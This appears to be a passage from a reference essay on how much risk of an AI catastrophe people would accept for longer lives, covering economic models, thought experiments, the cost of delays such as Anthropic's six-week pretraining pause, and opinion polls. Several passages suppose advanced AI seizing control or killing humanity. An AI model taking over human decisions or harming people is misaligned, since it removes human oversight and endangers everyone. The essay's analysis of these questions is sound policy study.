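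A further version adds safety tests. Researchers begin with no idea which of seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, is the true risk, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is then to launch soon after good results and to hold back after bad ones. In the scenario above, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years after AGI and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In a scenario with somewhat faster safety progress, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the average risk slightly. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

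The case for hurrying is much weaker if people would live longer anyway. If mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 once AGI existed but before it was widely deployed, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. In this model, somebody who underrates ordinary medicine, as many patients in the HIV survey did, would launch too early.

Bostrom does not claim that the model supports any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and the paper lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A bad pause could be worse than none, but that is a judgment about governments, which the life-expectancy calculation does not address.

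### Longer lives against higher incomes

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, started with money and added longer lives afterwards. In the main model, somebody who wants to maximize everyone's well-being, including that of people born later, decides whether to use advanced AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. The highest acceptable risk is

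**1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being with AI)**

This is Bostrom's formula with well-being in place of years. The well-being gained from faster growth depends on the curvature of utility, usually written as γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a γ of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a γ above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can't rise above a certain ceiling, however much people consume.

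Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set the scale. That value is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, so a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average American's yearly consumption of about $40,000. With a γ of 2, a year of life is then worth 7 − 1 ÷ *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. That gives 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it grows tenfold, and never more than 7. Because 6 is already close to 7, someone with these preferences would not accept a large risk of death even for infinite wealth.

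| Curvature (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality | AI makes consumption infinite at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Each entry is the highest extinction risk worth accepting. When AI only makes people richer, the limit falls from 35 percent to 2 percent as γ rises from 1 to 3. When AI also cuts annual mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the limit stays above 25 percent even for the most cautious people (γ = 3). Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the extinction risk. Extra money loses value as people get richer, but a lower chance of dying of disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe.

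Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and mortality adds another 1 percent, so a life comes to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, discounted years. With a γ of 2, each year without AI starts at a value of 6 and rises toward 7 as incomes grow, for a total of 325. Faster growth from AI raises the total to 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or about 4.9 percent. If mortality also halves, a life comes to 1 ÷ 0.015, or 67, discounted years. The total is then 458, and the limit rises to 1 − 325 ÷ 458, or 29 percent.

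The same formula can separate the two benefits, though the paper does not do this. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the limit would be 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from longer lives. Cutting mortality by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would justify a risk of about 5 percent, slightly more than raising growth from 2 percent to 10 percent forever would. This supports the view that medicine is the strongest argument for AI, but it also means that the case depends almost entirely on a fall in mortality that nobody has yet observed.

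Jones has a simpler model in which every year of using AI adds 10 percent to consumption and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. With a γ of 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With a γ of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the best choice for both values of γ is not to use AI at all. Since nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, Jones does not offer any of these results as an answer to whether to keep using AI.

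If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't change mortality, people who discount the future less should accept less risk, because they place more value on the future that extinction would destroy. With a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, discounting less raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer and those generations get more weight. Jones gives a simpler version with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their life expectancy doubles the total amount of life, so it is worth up to a 50 percent risk. On a person-affecting view, most of those lives would not count, so the result would not apply.

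The models also treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and that taking this into account could lower the limits.

### Why a similar model gives 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious results. They compare a world in which the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which an AI takes over the main decisions and the economy grows by 30 percent, but there is a one-time risk of immediate extinction. Their definition of "doom" also includes a permanent loss of human control, but this calculation treats doom as everyone dying. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28 percent. With a γ of 1 it is 45 percent, and with a γ of 2 it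 is about 1 in 87,000.

They leave out gains in individual lifespan, which Jones found to matter most, and this partly explains why their limits are lower. But Jones gets 4.9 percent from growth alone with a γ of 2, which is thousands of times as much. Most of the difference comes from the initial value of a year of life. Their published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. People who value their lives that highly have almost nothing to gain from getting richer.

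If a year of life is valued at 6 years' pay instead of 430, and the rest of Growiec and Prettner's calculation stays the same, the limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The lower limit is therefore a poor guide to the risks people accept, since workers and drivers do not behave as if a year of life were worth 430 years' pay. As a separate reason for caution, Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may rightly fear extinction more than individuals fear death, because families can have more children after a death but nobody can after an extinction. It would be clearer to include that argument in the loss from a catastrophe, like the factor of 11, than in the value of a year of life.

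They also ask how much people should be willing to pay for safety if AI cannot be stopped. Even with a γ of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This figure is based on the same starting values, but here consumption grows by 30 percent a year, so people could give up most of it and still soon be rich.

### Working backward from an answer

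None of these papers surveyed the public. Each limit follows from assumed preferences, so 97 percent, 29 percent and 0.28 percent are not competing estimates of what people would accept. They are useful as benchmarks because the same calculation can be run in reverse to find the preferences that would justify a person's stated limit.

Suppose a person with 40 years left to live would accept at most a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life. For the risk and the gain to balance at that threshold, the person must count the catastrophe as a loss 99 times as large as the gain, or 1,980 years. That is about 50 times the 40 years they would lose through their own death alone. They might care that much about their children and later generations. They might also doubt that AI would deliver the 20 years, or give less weight to years that are four decades away, and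 either would make the implied loss smaller.

If the same person also answers 1 percent when offered a life of 1,400 years, that implies they consider the catastrophe about 3,400 times as bad as their own death. The offer of a longer life shouldn't change anyone's view of a catastrophe that much, so giving the same answer both times suggests that the person either gives very little weight to years beyond an ordinary lifespan or has a fixed idea of what risk is tolerable. The sickle cell patients seem to have treated risks of 10 and 30 percent in much the same way.

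A person who would accept a 60 percent risk for 20 more years is above the 33 percent benchmark even if they care only about themselves. They may expect life after AI to be much better than life now, and if it is twice as good, the benchmark rises to 67 percent. They may also be thinking of a dying relative who cannot wait, or they may not believe the catastrophe would happen.

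## Thought experiments about gambling on AI for longer life

Many readers find a limit of 97 percent absurd, and the formula behind it does not explain why. Philosophers often handle such conflicts between a formula and intuition by inventing cases that differ in one respect and noting where their own reaction changes. People who argue about AI have invented many such cases. The reactions come mostly from the writers and their readers, so the cases are better evidence of why people would take or refuse a risk than of how many would do either.

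### Russian roulette and heart surgery

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers has a 1-in-6 chance of dying, gains nothing by surviving, and could have avoided the risk by not playing. Bostrom replaces the player with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of sudden death that accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health.

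The two cases can carry the same chance of immediate death but differ in how long the person would live without the gamble and how much they gain by surviving it. The table uses invented numbers and adds a healthy 30-year-old, whose situation is closer to most people's.

| Who faces a 1-in-6 chance of dying now | Years left if they decline | Years left if they survive | Average years if they accept |
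|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette player | 40 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Heart patient | 0.5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Healthy 30-year-old, offered a preventive operation | 40 | 50 | 41.7 |

The player should refuse and the heart patient should accept. The 30-year-old comes out slightly ahead by accepting, but could do better by waiting if the operation will become safer. If the risk halves in ten years, and we ignore the small chance of dying in the meantime, waiting gives ten years and then an 11-in-12 chance of 40 more, or 46.7 years on average. The heart patient can't wait, because they won't live ten years without the operation.

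Bostrom accepts that a patient might postpone a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, and he lists the arrival of a more skillful surgeon among the things the patient should consider. The comparison with surgery is persuasive largely because the patient is months from death. Many people are in that position, but billions of healthy adults and children are not. Bostrom would answer that healthy people are in more danger than they think, because other new technologies also threaten civilization, and that superintelligence could help protect people from those technologies.

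Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, prefers a driving analogy to roulette. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls an earlier comparison with someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Slowing to 50 km/h would not be enough, and the driver has to stop. As in roulette, the driver loses nothing by stopping. But if a passenger in the back seat is having a heart attack, the driver has a reason to keep moving, though perhaps at walking pace. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether people consider the patients it could save, and how close they think a catastrophe is.

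### A plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing

People who favor caution also ask who would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it thought there was a 10 percent chance of a crash that killed everyone. They expect the answer to be nobody. In one online exchange, a person thought that almost everyone would refuse to take the same risk to visit an ordinary country, but that opinions would be much more mixed if the plane were flying to a place without disease, scarcity or war.

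That is a guess about other people, but a plausible one, and someone can consistently refuse the ordinary flight but take the one to the place without disease. A person with 40 years left, or 60 in the place without disease, would get 54 years on average by taking a flight with a 10% risk of death (0.9 × 60).

Another participant pointed out that the plane might land safely and still not reach that place, since AI could kill no one and still cure very little. If the plane otherwise lands somewhere ordinary, the flight is worth taking only if a safe landing brings at least a 22 percent chance of the extra 20 years. If the place offers 1,400 years, a chance of 1 in 300 is enough. The larger the gains people imagine from AI medicine, the less sure of them they need to be to accept the risk. Most people would be suspicious of an argument that justifies the flight on such a small chance.

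An ordinary passenger's family is usually at home, but if everyone in the world is on board, a passenger may consider a crash far worse than their own death. If they consider it 11 times as bad, as in the dam example, and have 40 years left to live, they should fly only if arriving safely adds at least 49 years to their life.

Disagreement among the engineers also makes the answers harder to interpret. If half of them put the chance of a crash at 10 percent and the other half think a crash is impossible, the average estimate is 5 percent, not 10. But many passengers would refuse to board whatever the average, because they would not trust an airline that flies a plane its own engineers disagree about. Their refusal would tell us very little about the highest risk they would accept.

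### A 97 percent risk, or 97 percent of people

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic compared two deals, a gamble and a lottery. In the gamble, there is a 97 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. In the lottery, AI is certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and the rest live 1,400 years.

In both the gamble and the lottery, each person has a 97 percent chance of dying, and the average remaining life is 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), slightly more than the 40 years people have now. Judged by life expectancy, the two are equally good and both are a little better than doing nothing. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in the model could stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

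The critic assumed that people would find the lottery abhorrent and argued that the gamble is worse, because the lottery leaves about 250 million survivors, whose descendants could rebuild, while the gamble usually leaves nobody. By this argument, anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the lottery, and anyone who finds the lottery monstrous should find the gamble more so.

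The critic also tried to answer likely objections. If the lottery seems worse because it separates families, the draw could take whole clusters of relatives and friends. If AI would bring benefits besides long life, the survivors could have those as well. The argument also doesn't depend on a risk as high as 97 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. A lottery with the same risk would kill 2.6 billion people.

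Bostrom had denied that the model shows what risk is acceptable. He also answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes match exactly. He added that a random draw gives everyone equal chances but produces very unequal results, and some people care about results. The critic admitted to having overlooked the point about results but thought that the argument still held.

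Road deaths support Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing. A country of 250 million people accepts about 50,000 road deaths a year in return for being able to drive, but it would never agree to execute 50,000 people chosen by lot for the same convenience. If a risk were unacceptable whenever a lottery that killed as many people would be, cars would have to be banned.

But the distinction also weakens the case for a fast launch. If killing people is worse than letting them die, the deaths that developers would cause in an AI catastrophe count for more than the deaths of people who fall ill while the world waits. Bostrom describes a launch as allowing technological progress to continue, which fits a government that chooses not to step in but poorly describes a company that trains and launches the system.

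A small change to the lottery helps show what is wrong with it. Suppose everyone has to take an injection that has a 97 percent chance of killing them, independently of what happens to anybody else. The death toll is practically the same as in the lottery, but nobody picks the victims. This is surely still horrifying, so the trouble must lie mostly in the number of deaths and the lack of choice. The gamble on AI shares both features. If people could refuse the injection, much of the horror would go, even though some would accept it. About a quarter of the HIV patients in Boston said they would accept a cure with a 99 percent risk of death.

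### What a year of delay costs

Advocates of speed ask their opponents to think about the people who die during a pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented every one of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives. If the delay also makes an AI catastrophe less likely, each percentage point of risk it removes saves 82 million lives on average. The two sides balance when

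**cut in catastrophe risk = 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points**

One advocate of faster AI development gave two examples that fit this rule. The advocate would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, 13 times the break-even cut, and would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by 1 point, about an eighth of the 7.6 points needed. The advocate estimated that the ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. At today's death rate the figure is about 620 million, but the delay would still not be worthwhile under the rule.

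The figure of 0.76 depends on several assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death from the first day | 0.76 points |
| People still die at the rate of healthy young adults | 0.69 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.08 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years | 0.15 points |
| The launch carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe | 0.38 points |
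| The launch carries a 95 percent risk of catastrophe | 0.04 points |
| A death in a shared catastrophe is 11 times as bad | 0.07 points |
| The delay has a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent | 1.7 points |

The assumption that AI would prevent every death is the least realistic. One skeptic pointed out that researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine quickly, and that trials and manufacturing took most of the time. An optimist replied that a hundred million AI planners working without rest could have sped up manufacturing and delivery too, and that even after years of trials AI might bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. Another person doubted that the companies would share their cures, since poor people already die of diseases that doctors know how to treat. If AI prevents only a tenth of deaths at first, or reaches only a tenth of the people who need it, waiting would forgo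 a tenth as many lives, so a tenth as large a reduction in risk would justify it.

Counting lives instead of years also favors faster AI development. If AI offers survivors 1,400 years, a dying 80-year-old loses about as much by missing it as a child does, so counting their lives equally makes sense. But if AI medicine adds only 10 years, each person who dies during the delay loses 10 years, while the average victim of a catastrophe loses 50, the 40 they had left plus the 10 they would have gained.

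The two rows with a high risk at launch matter because waiting costs lives only if the launch would have gone well. The general formula is approximately

**cut that justifies a year's delay = 0.76 points × (1 − risk at launch)**

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, agree that delay would lose lives if superintelligence worked as its advocates hope. But they are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill those same people, so they think delay would lose almost no lives. If the risk of catastrophe at launch were 95 percent, a year's wait would be justified even if it lowered that risk by only 1 in 2,600.

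The multiplier of 11 stands for concern about later generations, and the advocate of speed made two replies to it. The first was that an asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build a civilization of their own. The disaster would be terrible, but the loss would be limited to the eight billion people alive at the time. The second was that nobody can predict effects over millions of years, and that people ignore such predictions in other areas. No one would support a ruinous war for the sake of benefits in a billion years. The second reply is strong, but the first depends on accepting a civilization of machines as a reasonable substitute for one's grandchildren, which few parents would.

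The person-affecting view is compatible with caution. One participant in a related discussion thought that, even if only people alive today counted, it would probably be worth keeping AI systems no better than top human experts for about ten years, using them for safety research and to reduce deaths in the meantime. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends largely on how much risk it would remove. The advocate thought it would remove very little, because planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through use rather than through pauses. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because most people were not on the plane, whereas an AI catastrophe might not leave most people alive to learn from it.

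Another objection is that a society that accepts a 1-percentage-point risk of extinction to avoid each year of delay would have a 63 percent chance of being extinct after a century (1 − 0.99^100). That would be true if it faced a new gamble every year, but a successful launch of superintelligence would probably prevent most ordinary deaths, which would remove the reason to gamble again.

Bostrom's timing model requires a larger cut in risk than this arithmetic does, because it assumes people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan but implies 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number, since most people alive are too young to be close to death. If the risk at launch is 20 percent, a one-year wait breaks even in the model when it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. At today's death rate, it breaks even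 at 0.6 points. The actual rate is the better guide for a pause of a few years, so the shorter waits in the model are probably too short.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed a training delay in an essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

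If life-saving AI medicine also arrived six weeks later, and it would have prevented every death from its original arrival date on, the delay would lead to about 7.1 million deaths (42 days × 170,000 deaths a day). The delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, or 1 in 1,150.

The real slip in medicine is probably far shorter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's model finds that the delay puts back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If medicine slipped by the same two or three days, the delay would lose 340,000 to 510,000 lives, and it would break even if it lowered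 the risk of catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. Medicine might also not slip at all, because other companies went on training models that might find the same cures.

A delay of only three days also limits the benefits. It gives governments and outside researchers almost no time to prepare, so nearly all of the benefit has to come from making Anthropic's next model safer and harder to steal. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000 is a modest goal for six weeks of that work, but nobody can measure whether the work achieved it.

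Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026) put such waits into the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They found that research would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table applies the same arithmetic to their results.

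| Delay | Slip in life-saving AI | Deaths in that time | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, Lifland's estimate | 2 to 3 days | 0.3 to 0.5 million | 0.004 to 0.006 points |
| 14-day wait for each model, Gould and Bostock's estimate | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| Six-week training delay, if medicine slipped as much | 42 days | 7.1 million | 0.09 points |
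| 60-day wait for each model, Gould and Bostock's estimate | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| Ten-year pause | 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points |

Häggström made a rougher calculation for the 14-day wait. If people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, the waits would give them 84 more days. Häggström wrote that three more months of life would normally be a wonderful present, but that Amodei could also decide not to build the AI at all. Lifland wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic proposes, because making the risk very small would take many years. Somebody who puts the risk today at 25 percent and thinks ten years of work would remove most of it should accept the loss in the bottom row, but for somebody who puts it at 2 percent, no amount of safety progress could justify a ten-year delay.

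### Now or never

Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but they want people to take the time to do it properly. They write that someone who feels ill at high altitude should look for a path down the mountain, not jump off a cliff. Their alternatives include gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI tools built for narrow purposes. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

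Advocates of speed doubt that these paths would be enough. The advocate who compared one-year and ten-year delays argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not exist yet, such as large plants for liquefying helium. On this view, only AI that can do most kinds of work will cure aging, and that same breadth of ability makes it dangerous. In another exchange, somebody suggested spending the roughly $200 billion a year that goes into AI on longevity research, which gets less than $10 billion. The reply was that people are not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that advanced AI could almost surely restore a person from an appropriately preserved brain. Nobody has ever done this, so the odds are unknown, and very few people have signed up for brain preservation.

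The more serious worry is that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that heavy investment drives most of the current progress, and that a pause would frighten investors away and probably start an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe, because everyone alive today would die of something else.

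In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), AI researcher Katja Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. The analogy works only for someone who already believes the danger is severe. To someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, a pause looks more like a harmful overreaction to an unlikely danger.

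The importance of this disagreement depends partly on how much longer AI would let people live. If AI would have saved everyone alive, as many of them would die under a permanent pause as in a catastrophe. Each 1 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore adds about 1 percentage point to the cut in risk needed to justify it, more than a year of ordinary deaths adds. If AI would extend people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, each person would lose 20 years in a permanent pause and 60 in a catastrophe, so the 1 percent chance adds a third of a point. Anyone who cares about later generations will think a permanent pause much less bad than a catastrophe, since people would go on having children.

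Even wolajacy expects computers to keep improving during an AI winter, which makes a long delay more likely than a permanent one, though for an 80-year-old there is no difference between them.

### Waiting until the last possible moment

Most people who want faster AI say they want it for everyone, but a writer in an online forum described a more selfish wish, partly to find out why nobody seemed to admit to it. The wish was for AI to arrive at the last moment when the writer and the writer's family would still be alive to benefit, since an earlier arrival would expose them to unnecessary risk and a later one would come after they had died. The writer could find no logical fault in this and thought it matched how most people behave, since they care far more about their relatives than about distant generations.

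One person who replied compared the writer's view to the morality of a cartoon villain, because it trades everyone's lives against somebody's immortality. Another thought most decent people would give up their own life to keep their civilization from going extinct. Others agreed with the writer, including one who did not care about a glorious future without the people they loved.

One reply proposed a sharper test. People choose whether AI medicine arrives in time for them and their family, with some risk of catastrophe, or after their deaths, when the same medicine would help other people and the risk would be lower. The person who proposed the test expected many to choose the earlier medicine. Someone else pointed out that this depends on how much lower the other risk is. Accepting a 10 percent risk instead of 9.9 percent to save one's children is easy to understand, but accepting 10 percent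 instead of 0.1 percent is harder to understand. The largest gap someone would accept measures how much extra risk to the world they would impose to save their own family.

Purely selfish people also disagree, mainly because of their ages. A healthy 25-year-old has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying within the year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year would want a reduction of about 5 points. The writer expected any open discussion to become a negotiation over who gets left behind, with no way to compensate those people. The wish also can't come true for everyone, because about 170,000 people reach their last possible moment every day.

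People with dying relatives do not always want faster AI development either. One writer, whose grandparents were in their nineties, thought that faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years, but still wanted to slow it down because the risk of catastrophe seemed too high. A reader replied that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying and reached the same conclusion.

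### Who has to agree

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks it might be asking too much to require everyone on Earth to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, since then nobody ever could. But requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population seems reasonable to him for what he considers the most momentous action in history.

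Häggström doubts that a majority would agree. He expects that most ordinary people, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95 percent, or 20, or even 1, but would ask what the questioner had been smoking. A reader objected that 1 percent was clearly worth it and that even 20 deserved serious thought, and suggested a study to find out what others think. Häggström admitted that the evidence from personal experience was anecdotal. The HIV patients in Boston were just as divided. Some refused any risk of death, and others accepted a very high one. An incredulous answer is also hard to interpret, because the person may think the risk is outrageous or may not believe that anybody will live to 1,000.

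If 60 percent of the world voted to accept a 1 percent risk, more than three billion people would still face it against their will. In the plane example, the airline could leave behind anyone who refused to fly.

People who want AI soon can also object that nobody asked them about waiting. After one call for a moratorium, an advocate of speed pointed out that a person with a terminal illness may not live until Christmas, and added that governments can only enforce caution by coercion, so freedom to innovate should be the default. Yet drug regulators already make sick people wait for trials to finish, and even people who think the regulators are too slow rarely claim that a patient has a right to a drug that might kill other people. A dying person's consent covers only the risk to that person. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether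 they want to put their families in such danger for a possible cure, or asked the families.

Häggström expects some defenders of a fast launch to say that people are confused about what they really want, and that going ahead would respect their true preferences. The medical surveys give this argument some support, because many answers came from people who had misunderstood their illness or the question. But anyone who sets aside what people say needs other evidence of what they want. Bostrom's calculation cannot provide it, because the preference for more years of life is one of its assumptions.

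## Polls and surveys on AI catastrophe and AI medicine

Pollsters could test Häggström's guess by asking people for the highest risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The closest existing poll seems to be a small one on an online forum whose readers often discuss AI risk. For one question, respondents marked on a probability scale the P(doom) at which developing AGI becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1 percent.

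Before answering, people were asked to consider whether a good outcome would mean an indefinite lifespan for everyone alive, how much safer a pause could make AI, and how likely a temporary pause is to become permanent. The poll shows that some people will answer such a question with a number, but only five to seven people answered, and they had chosen to take part. Even if six people were a random sample of the forum, there would be a 3 percent chance (2 × ½⁶) that all six fell on the same side of the forum's true median. We could then be fairly confident only that the true median is between the lowest answer and the highest, and one respondent said 80 percent. The poll provides almost no information about the general public.

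The reasons people gave are more useful than the median. The respondent who said 80 percent was thinking mostly of outcomes in which AI takes control but leaves people alive and helps them end poverty and aging, and also wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI. Someone who answers 1 percent and takes "doom" to mean human extinction may not disagree with that respondent very much. Another reader rejected the question because even a 0.01 percent risk means about 820,000 expected deaths, an objection much like that of the critic who compared Bostrom's gamble to a lottery. A dozen people also estimated the chance of mass deaths from AGI, with a median of 15 percent. If they resembled the people who named a limit, the typical respondent thought the risk was 15 times the highest they would accept.

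### A website and a red button

Kruger's *should we build asi* asks website visitors to vote in an imaginary global poll on whether to build superintelligence. It would have a 90 percent chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone richer than today's richest person, and a 10 percent chance of killing every human being. Developers would build it only if a majority voted yes.

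Because the odds are fixed, a vote shows only whether a person's maximum acceptable risk is above or below 10 percent. Someone who votes no might accept a 9 percent risk or none at all. By the life-expectancy calculations, a person who cares only about living longer should vote yes, while someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year and thinks a shared death is 11 times as bad as an individual one should vote no, because their limit was 7 percent. The offer also includes wealth, so a yes may have nothing to do with medicine. The page also includes quotes from AI researchers and executives who estimate the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which makes 10 percent look ordinary. Any tally from a page like this describes only the people who happened to find it.

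Members of the public will answer strange questions about mass death. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) surveyed 1,112 American adults in early May 2026 and asked half of them to imagine everyone in the world voting privately by pressing a blue or red button. If more than half press blue, everybody survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red guarantees survival, yet 64 percent chose blue and 19 percent chose red. Only about one in six chose neither.

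It is easy to be brave in a hypothetical question, and some people may not have noticed that red was safe. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people care only about their own survival, which produces the highest limits on AI risk.

The large representative polls ask about the danger, the speed of development and the benefits separately, or offer a choice between caution and progress with no numbers attached. They don't ask people to weigh a stated risk of catastrophe against a stated number of lives saved.

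### Fear of AI, and how fast to go

In an October 2025 survey for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful.

Public attention rose sharply in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. A few days later, the polling firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 American adults for *Politico*. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain it could. Another 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.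 Because of its timing, the poll probably caught fear near its peak. But opinion about AI's effect on people's daily lives changed little between March and the end of September, when 53 percent told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good.

Several polls made people choose between caution and something else. The table includes the *Politico* poll, whose overall totals come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It also includes Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an online poll from *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a blog post by someone who paid a polling company to ask Americans unusual questions.

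| Poll | Choice | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Pause, since AI is advanced enough, or continue for its benefits | 48% | 31% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Let the US fall behind to make AI safer, or take the risk to keep its lead | 43% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards even if they slow AI down | 86% in favor | 9% against |
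| *my hobby running deranged surveys* | Whether building superintelligent AI is a good idea | 75% bad | 6% good |

Of the representative polls in this reference, the one in the first row comes closest to asking about the trade, because one of its answers mentions benefits. In that poll, 78 percent of people saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, 7 percent saw none, and about 15 percent gave no answer. Even if everyone in the last two groups wanted to continue, they would make up only 22 of the 31 percent who did. So at least 9 percent of Americans, give or take a couple of points for sampling error, think AI might destroy humanity and would continue anyway for the benefits. The true share is probably a good deal larger, because the people who saw no risk or gave no answer would not all have chosen to continue.

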